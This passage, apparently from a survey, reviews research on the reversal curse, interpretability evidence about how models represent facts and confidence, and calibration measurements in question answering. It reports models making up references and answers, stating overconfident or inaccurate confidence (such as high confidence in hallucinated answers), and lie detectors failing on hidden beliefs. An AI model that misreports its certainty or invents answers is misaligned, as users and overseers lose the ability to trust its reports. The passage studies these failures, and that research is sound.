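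*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. We can picture its weights as a table of links between entities. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar sentences strengthens the links from each wife to her husband. The links from husbands to wives all stay equal, so when the network is prompted for Bob's wife, it gives every woman in the data the same score. This matches the equal probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured.

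Ma and colleagues also argue that left-to-right models can avoid the problem. They added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about marriages. In the simplified transformer, these sentences change the solution that training favors, so that the model also learns the correct links from husbands to wives. A language model with a billion weights reached 50% accuracy on reversed questions about real-world relations when trained with such sentences, and almost zero without them. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which a real model would have to learn in pretraining.

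Other remedies make the model predict in both directions. A fine-tuning method in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) raised a Llama model's accuracy on one reversed task by about 70 percentage points. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) instead placed a copy of each training sentence, with some words blanked out, before the sentence itself. The model still writes from left to right, but it sometimes has to fill in a name from the description. This raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. When they never blanked out the names, accuracy fell to 0%.

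Their result suggests that a model has to practice predicting the name from the description, whereas Ma and colleagues' model never did. The studies used different models and facts, so it isn't clear whether their results conflict. Both are evidence that left-to-right generation isn't the only cause. Text diffusion models learn to fill gaps from both sides, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which they still fail on some reversed questions.

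A model that can recall a fact in both directions may have learned it separately in each. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse, and in Gemma the two were no more closely connected than those for two unrelated facts, though they tested only for linear connections. Similarly, according to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), existing methods for editing a fact in a model's weights change the answer in one direction but not in the other.

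Some apparent failures to reverse a statement are harmless, because not every statement has a valid reverse. "A robin is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a robin." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original fact supports it.

The training data for today's models includes most well-known facts in both orders, and an assistant that can search may not need to reverse anything. But researchers still treat the reversal curse as a real limit for facts that appear in only one order. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) describes a way around it. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could score each name in a list of celebrities by how strongly it predicts "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as the mother. The highest score identifies the son, much as a run of heads identifies the 90% coin in the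 two-coin example. In the paper's tests, answers chosen this way were more accurate than answers chosen by scores in the reverse direction. A low probability for the right answer may therefore mean only that the question reverses the order in which the fact appeared in training.

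## Evidence from inside large models about facts and confidence

Researchers look for patterns in a large model's activations that accompany something recognizable, such as a familiar name or a wrong answer, because text written by people provides no exact belief states to compare with the activations. They find these patterns with probes, then test whether the output depends on them. They often do this by steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Some patterns that probes detect very accurately have no effect on the output, or have the opposite of the expected effect.

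### Facts as intermediate steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, arrived at particular answers. Because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, they trained a stand-in for part of the network with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once and many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They then worked out which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced a token. The stand-in copies the original only roughly, so they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the real model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

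For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the trace showed one path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and another, more direct path. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". The model had therefore used a representation of the state, although the prompt never names it.

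This is evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a model's states concern only which tokens occur together. A stricter test would check whether an edit works in other wordings and languages. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to that by asking a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found in an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. But they had to use six times the features' normal strength, so the edit may not closely resemble what the network does without intervention.

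Weak edits to a model's activations can also mislead researchers. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, changed a small model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" by using the difference between its activations for France and for Germany. "Berlin" then had a probability of 39.3%. Changes below a certain size mostly disappeared within one or two layers, so a researcher who tried only small changes might have concluded that the answer didn't depend on these activations.

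### Recognizing a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", guessing as a base model would. When a user asked the same thing in the chat format, the model apologized and replied that it could find no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Activating the known-name and known-answer features for the question about Batkin made the model output an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the known-answer features for the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

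The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required unnaturally strong changes.

The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-name and known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had already declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The circuit seems to respond to how familiar the person is, which is a poor guide to whether the model has learned the particular fact. This helps to explain invented references, which the theorem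 about facts seen once doesn't explain well. The risk may be greatest for people whose names the model recognizes but whose work it hasn't learned in detail.

Other models can have the opposite default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a model that attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. Just one of the 32,768 features analyzed accounted for the effect of the model's "refusal direction". It did so by promoting "As", the word that opens the model's refusals. The same search found no comparable feature for made-up answers, only features for topic, phrasing and format, so a monitor designed to detect a "hallucination feature" would not work on such a model. The paper attributes the difference in defaults to post-training, which is plausible because pretraining gives a model little reason to decline.

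A model can even distinguish real things from invented ones without using that distinction to decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026) found a direction in the activations that perfectly separated real places and other entities from invented ones. Yet when the question was about the capital of the invented "Norlandia", a late layer gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the beginning of that name. The same direction also lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal, which pushed the model towards making up an answer.

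### Choosing words ahead of time

Predicting one token can require information about later ones. Suppose writers follow "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" 70% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time. A good predictor gives "an" a probability of 70%, the total probability of the phrases that begin with it. A network could memorize this figure, or it could represent "accountant" before producing "an".

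Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the second mechanism in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. This test is stricter than checking whether a probe can predict the word. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always counts upwards in twos, even though that model needs no plan.

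Features for words such as "accountant" were active in the models before the article appeared. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five made it more probable where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models already tended to predict. Only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always predicted "a". The middle-sized models also used these features, but fewer were active when those models failed.

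Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted "like" halfway through the line, so the probability of "like" depended partly on a word planned for about four tokens later. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because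 their features didn't capture the plan.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have tried open models, with mixed results:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* (2026) | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the line break, and steering there changes the rhyme. Neither is true of Llama |
| *Where's the Plan?* (2026) | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, several sizes | Probes predict the rhyme better at the line break than just after it. In Gemma 3, the gap in accuracy grows from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion |
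| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | The larger models rhyme more than half the time and represent what to rhyme with, but seldom plan far ahead |

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin reports the clearest negative result on whether models plan rhymes in advance, from tests of four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Steering did work just before the rhyming word, raising the probability of a chosen word to 0.48 in one model and 0.85 in another, but this shows only that the models can choose a rhyme at the last moment. Jacopin interprets the result as a limit on how far the Claude finding extends. That seems right, because the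 tested models are far smaller than Claude and the method could have missed plans stored in other features.

These results matter for Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration, which requires a base model to predict its answer before giving it. Producing "an" because "accountant" will follow is an example of this, though only one word ahead. The theory also requires the model to predict how probable its answer is, which the planning experiments don't test.

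### Probes for correctness

To compare probes with stated confidence, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In the earlier example of ten answers, four of the five at 90% confidence were right, as were two of the five at 60%, which gives 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

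Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but got only 57.2% of the answers right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55. The spread of its probabilities for the first token achieved 0.70, and probes on its activations achieved 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token. The activations therefore contained information about errors that users could not get from the model's stated confidence.

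This information can be well calibrated too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies an 8-billion-weight model that forecasts events. The model was often overconfident. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. A probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did (0.756 against 0.758), but the probe's expected calibration error was lower (0.044 against 0.093).

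A successful probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. To check this in five Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared probes that predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree with a classifier trained only on the words of the question. At the layer where the probe first became useful, it did no better than the word-based classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. On well-known facts in the 7-billion-weight assistant, the probe scored 0.80 and the word-based classifier 0.84. At their best layers, the probes beat the classifier in all 11 tests, though picking the best of 21 layers on the same questions slightly inflates their scores. Activations in later layers probably contain information that the word-based classifier misses, but a probe's score at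 an early layer is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Probes also have to work on material unlike their training data. On questions from Sky Sports, a source outside its training data, the forecasting probe had a calibration error of 0.064, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. This was a modest test, because a new set of news questions changes only the subject. Cooney's activation-based lie detectors failed a harder test, the move from prompted lies to hidden beliefs, which can change how the network represents a false answer.

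*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) extends probing to errors in the middle of a calculation. Its probes detected that a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the final output looked plausible. The paper also warns that being able to read such a state doesn't mean being able to predict what the model will do.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

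A model asked how sure it is of an answer could work out a rating then, by going back over the question and answer, or retrieve an evaluation it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and a rating request that ended with a colon. In a transformer, activations at a token can't depend on later tokens. So if the activations at the line break contain a rating, the model computed it before receiving the request.

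| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Added a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break | The stated confidence rose or fell, most strongly for changes in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35 |
| Erased the information in the answer, then restored the original activations at the line break only | The original confidence partly returned |
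| Moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one | Confidence fell. Moving them between two high-confidence questions had no such effect |
| Stopped the colon from receiving information directly from the line break | About 21% of ratings changed, compared with about 10% in a control |
| Stopped the colon from receiving information directly from the question and answer | About 10% of ratings changed, as in the control |

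The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Probes could also read confidence at the token after the line break, but changing the activations there had no effect. Without these interventions, a researcher might have mistaken that token for part of the mechanism.

Blocking the path from the line break changed only a minority of ratings, and only when the prompt was short. With a longer prompt, the information probably passed through some of the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the main source of the rating but not the only one. Their evidence for an early evaluation is strong, but it is less certain how much of the final rating comes from that evaluation.

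Next-token training can plausibly produce such an evaluation even if it isn't an explicit training target. Whether an answer looks right affects what people write next, such as a correction, so representing this could lower a model's loss on later tokens, much as belief states do in small models.

The rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Changing the activations that produce the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did,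 with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's stated confidence and the better estimate a probe can find lie in different directions in the model's activations, which may explain why the model doesn't state the better estimate. They had the Qwen2.5-7B base model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained another probe on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

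This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the figure suggests that the probes are unrelated, not that the model represents the two quantities separately. Perpendicular probes can also give similar readings: if two activations nearly always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the other, but their readings will almost match. When Miao and Ungar instead compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity at layer 21 was +0.26, so stated confidence and accuracy overlap a little in this model.

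The overlap depends on the task. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". Steering confidence in these responses also made the answers less accurate, so they recommend asking for the rating in a separate run.

On trivia questions, steering a separate confidence rating moved Llama 3.1 8B's average from 48.1% down to 17.8% or up to 87.7%. A direction learned from mathematics problems also changed ratings on other subjects, though only slightly in Qwen. The same direction can therefore change a model's ratings without any change in the evidence for its answers. Miao and Ungar read the model's accuracy estimate with a probe and steered the rating to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

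### Confidence as willingness to commit

A model's stated confidence may track whether it will commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a method adapted from animal experiments. A model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later, it was given its answer again and had to either commit to showing it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". When the model rated its confidence, the prompt did not mention this later choice.

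Across eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and the reasoning models Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, a model's stated confidence predicted its later choice better than it predicted whether its answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For confidence based on the token probabilities of the answer options, the average difference was close to zero. Those probabilities are less informative in reasoning models, because they resolve much of the uncertainty during reasoning, before selecting an option.

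Such a difference can arise even if stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose the model with ten answers commits to the five it gives 90% confidence and abstains on the five it gives 60%. Its confidence then predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71. The gap is 0.29, even though the model based its choices only on its estimate of correctness.

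Kumaran dealt with this by removing the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So part of the rating affects the model's choices without being evidence about the answer. This doesn't establish that the model is reporting an intention to commit, because the results would look the same if the model misjudged its answers and the same misjudgment affected both the rating and the choice. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Either way, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by an answer than that the answer is true.

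The activations show the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Just before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared after the model answered. Along the abstention probe's direction, the answers formed two groups rather than a smooth range. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

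Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was perpendicular to the direction for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The component specific to stated confidence can therefore influence whether the model abstains, but so can the component specific to token probabilities.

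### Is there one confidence to report?

Keeling and Street's question of whether a model has a credence is harder to answer if the result depends on how the model is asked. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported that it does in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. They had decided in advance that rank correlations of at least 0.60 between formats would support a single stable quantity.

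| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | +0.247 |

Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models declined to answer in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated confidence of 90% or more.

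The correlation is low partly because the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings, which leaves little variation to correlate with the other formats. This can't explain why the labels, which don't come from the same scale, agreed so poorly with the choice to pass. The models are also small and old, and the result seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that ratings predict later commitment. The difference may be due to the size of the models, or to the points, which require a calculation that Kumaran's task did not.

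The evidence fits better with several internal quantities, which overlap to different degrees in different models. It is hard to reconcile with a single number that every rating reflects with some noise. In the layers that best predict abstention, the directions for stated confidence and token probabilities had a similarity of about 0.80 in Gemma 3, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. Ghosh and colleagues found moderate agreement between probes and sampled answers in most of their tests, but almost none between probes and raw stated confidence (a correlation of 0.086). The case for a single credence would be much stronger if one change to the activations shifted the numerical rating, the label and the choice to abstain together, in a model whose ratings aren't already close to 100.

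## Measurements of calibration in question answering

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence is informative without examining its activations. They ask it thousands of questions with known answers and compare its confidence with how often it is right. The results depend on which number they use as its confidence and on how developers trained the model.

### Three measures for one answer

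The answer to the question "Which planet has the most known moons?" is Saturn, though some older web pages name Jupiter. The numbers below are invented.

A researcher measures a letter probability by listing the options (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Uranus and (D) Neptune, then reading the next-token distribution at the point where the model has to write a letter. Suppose A gets 0.27, B 0.54, C 0.06 and D 0.03, with the other 0.10 spread over tokens that aren't options. Dividing B's 0.54 by the letters' total of 0.90 gives Saturn a probability of 0.60.

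To measure sampled confidence, the researcher leaves out the answer options, asks the question 50 times at temperature 1, and groups the answers by meaning. If 36 answers mean Saturn, 12 mean Jupiter and 2 mean Uranus, the sampled confidence is 36/50 = 0.72. Another 50 samples could easily give 0.66 or 0.78, because the standard error is about 0.06.

To measure stated confidence, the researcher asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct. The model writes "Saturn, 90%".

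| Measure | Confidence in Saturn | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.60 | Access to token probabilities, and a list of options |
| Sampled confidence | 0.72 | Many answers to the same question, and a way to group them |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | One reply |

The model answers the Saturn question correctly, but we need many questions to judge which measure is best. All three measures could be calibrated even though they give different numbers for Saturn, just as two weather forecasters with different information can give different chances of rain and both have good records.

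### Early measurements

The first results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the token probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, a team at Anthropic got better results with larger models that answered multiple-choice questions by letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. The probabilities that the largest model gave to the answer letters were close to how often those answers were right on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The letter format matters because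 each option is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability.

Choosing among listed options is easier than judging whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help.

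"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports experiments in which models answered a question and then judged whether the proposed answer was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability a model gave to "true" was usually near 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Judgments of short answers improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's own sampled answers. In another experiment, a model was trained to predict, before answering, what share of its sampled answers would be right. After training on trivia alone, its predictions separated trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On a test of completing passages from stories, the AUROC was only 0.606, and the predictions were uniformly too low.

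Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked badly overconfident, but that dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three tests. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the options, so RLHF had mainly exaggerated the differences between them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

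Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the same pattern, in which the base model was well calibrated but calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after RLHF. Even so, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

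Later work used base models to correct the calibration of assistants. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that does this without labeled answers. The method used a small pretrained model as a guide and cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical questions, it cut the error of a post-trained Llama model from 25.2% to 5.4%. The assistants' probabilities therefore still held enough information after post-training for a correction to work.

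### Semantic entropy

Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording, but users rarely supply a list of options. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups:

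H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

If all ten answers mean Saturn, the entropy is 0. If seven mean Saturn, two mean Jupiter and one means Uranus, it is 0.80. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be high even for ten different sentences that all name Saturn.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe on the activations. The probe did worse on questions that differed from its training questions.

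The results depend on how the software groups the answers. In one example, the model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If a model has learned a myth and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is 0.

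Semantic entropy also isn't a probability. It can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but an entropy of 0.80 doesn't give the chance that an answer is wrong. The Apple study tested whether the share of answers in the largest group gives that chance.

### The Apple experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from their theory of log loss that base models' sampled confidence would be calibrated when the models answered directly, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning could each break this calibration. They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

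The experiments used four sets of questions with open-ended answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition problems. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose to be difficult for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics) after writing out its reasoning.

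The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each set and measured sampled confidence from 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Simple code extracted the result from short answers and step-by-step solutions. Another language model reduced full-sentence answers to a short form, and on the factual questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

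| Model and style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Base model, word or sentence | Well calibrated on all four sets |
| Instruction-tuned model, word or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Base model, step-by-step mathematics | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, step-by-step mathematics | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion weights or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that the calibration of letter probabilities improved with model size. The two results are compatible, since a small model may struggle to connect an answer with its letter even if its freely written answers vary by the right amount.

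Calibration varied more among instruction-tuned models. Some were well calibrated, but many gave the same answer far more often than its accuracy justified. In the extreme case, all 50 samples for each question give the same answer. The model's calibration error then equals the share of questions it gets wrong, so a more accurate model can have a lower calibration error even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

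### Separating instruction tuning from preference training

Instruction-tuned models have usually been through several kinds of post-training, any of which could harm calibration. To separate their effects, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was only pretrained, the second also had supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the third had both, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

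The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were both better calibrated. So a model can learn to follow instructions without losing most of its calibration. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss and DPO doesn't. The comparison covers only one small model family from 2023, but all three versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining data can't explain the difference.

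### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues used their proposed adapter test to check whether models can predict their own answers, as the theory requires. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collecting 50 answers from each model to every GSM8K training problem. They then trained an adapter to produce these answers directly from the question, with the same frequencies. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to output the final result the model would have reached, without the reasoning.

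KL divergence measured how far each adapter's distribution was from the model's actual answers on new problems. Five models and three styles gave 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model was also well calibrated.

Most of the cases with poor predictions involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly. The exception, the smallest model answering in full sentences, is more informative because it was hard to predict and had a high calibration error even though it didn't reason first. The theory predicts this result, but it is only one case on one set of problems.

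### Confidence after reasoning

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through GSM8K problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, so the subject isn't the cause of the underconfidence.

Sampling takes a lot of compute when every answer involves a long derivation, so many researchers average the token probabilities of one derivation instead. This tends to produce overconfidence. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of the 199 tokens that merely carry out the method, and 0.3 to the one that determines the method. The average is 0.977. If that token had also had a probability of 0.98, the average would have been 0.98, so the doubtful step lowers the score by only about 0.003.

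Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, measured calibration in eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems. Scores that averaged over the full derivation had calibration errors of 32.7% to 42.4%, and stated confidence had an error of 35.0%. An alternative score reduced the error to 13.0%. To compute it, they ran a second model over the same derivation and counted the tokens at which the two models' next-token distributions strongly disagreed. The score starts at 0.95, falls by 0.09 for each of these tokens, and reaches its minimum of 0.05 at ten.

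The researchers chose those numbers by hand and set the threshold for "strongly disagree" separately for each family of models. Their score is therefore a useful warning signal for long mathematical solutions, but it does not measure either model's confidence. It also shows that the places where a derivation could have gone differently are more informative than its average token probability.

### Stated confidence in eleven models

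Most users don't see token probabilities or 50 sampled answers, but they can ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of these stated confidence levels in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their planned analyses before carrying them out. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

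On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. The average hides errors in both directions, as the results for two of the models show:

| Questions | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: right | o3: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
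| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |

In the last row, GPT-4o and o3 stated similar confidence on the logic puzzles, but GPT-4o was right on about a third of them and o3 on nearly all. A user who compared only their stated confidence would have trusted the less accurate model. The comparison includes only the 86 puzzles that every model answered in a usable format, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap in accuracy this large.

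Psychologists call this pattern, in which people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average confidence on a test is always 40% plus half its accuracy. Its confidence is then too low (87.5%) when it gets 95% right, and too high (60%) when it gets 40% right. At 80% the two match, so a researcher who used only a test of that difficulty would find no bias on average.

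An overall figure such as 88% against 79% therefore depends on the mix of questions. If the test had included only the science trivia and the reading passages, nearly all these models would have looked underconfident. The questions that cause overconfidence also change as models improve. For example, the logic puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong were easy for o3.

In a different kind of test, Michael and colleagues asked the models to rate answers and told them that the answers were their own. About 52% of the answers were right, and the rest were deliberate hallucinations. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%, with a calibration error of only 0.02. The ability to recognize a false answer varied widely even among reasoning models of about the same age.

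### Predicting how long people live

Comparing different tests can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because logic puzzles differ from science trivia in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks for a guess at his age at death and the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The sex, minimum age, and margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

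The researchers could calculate the correct probability from US government life tables. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, the chance that a guess of k is within r years is

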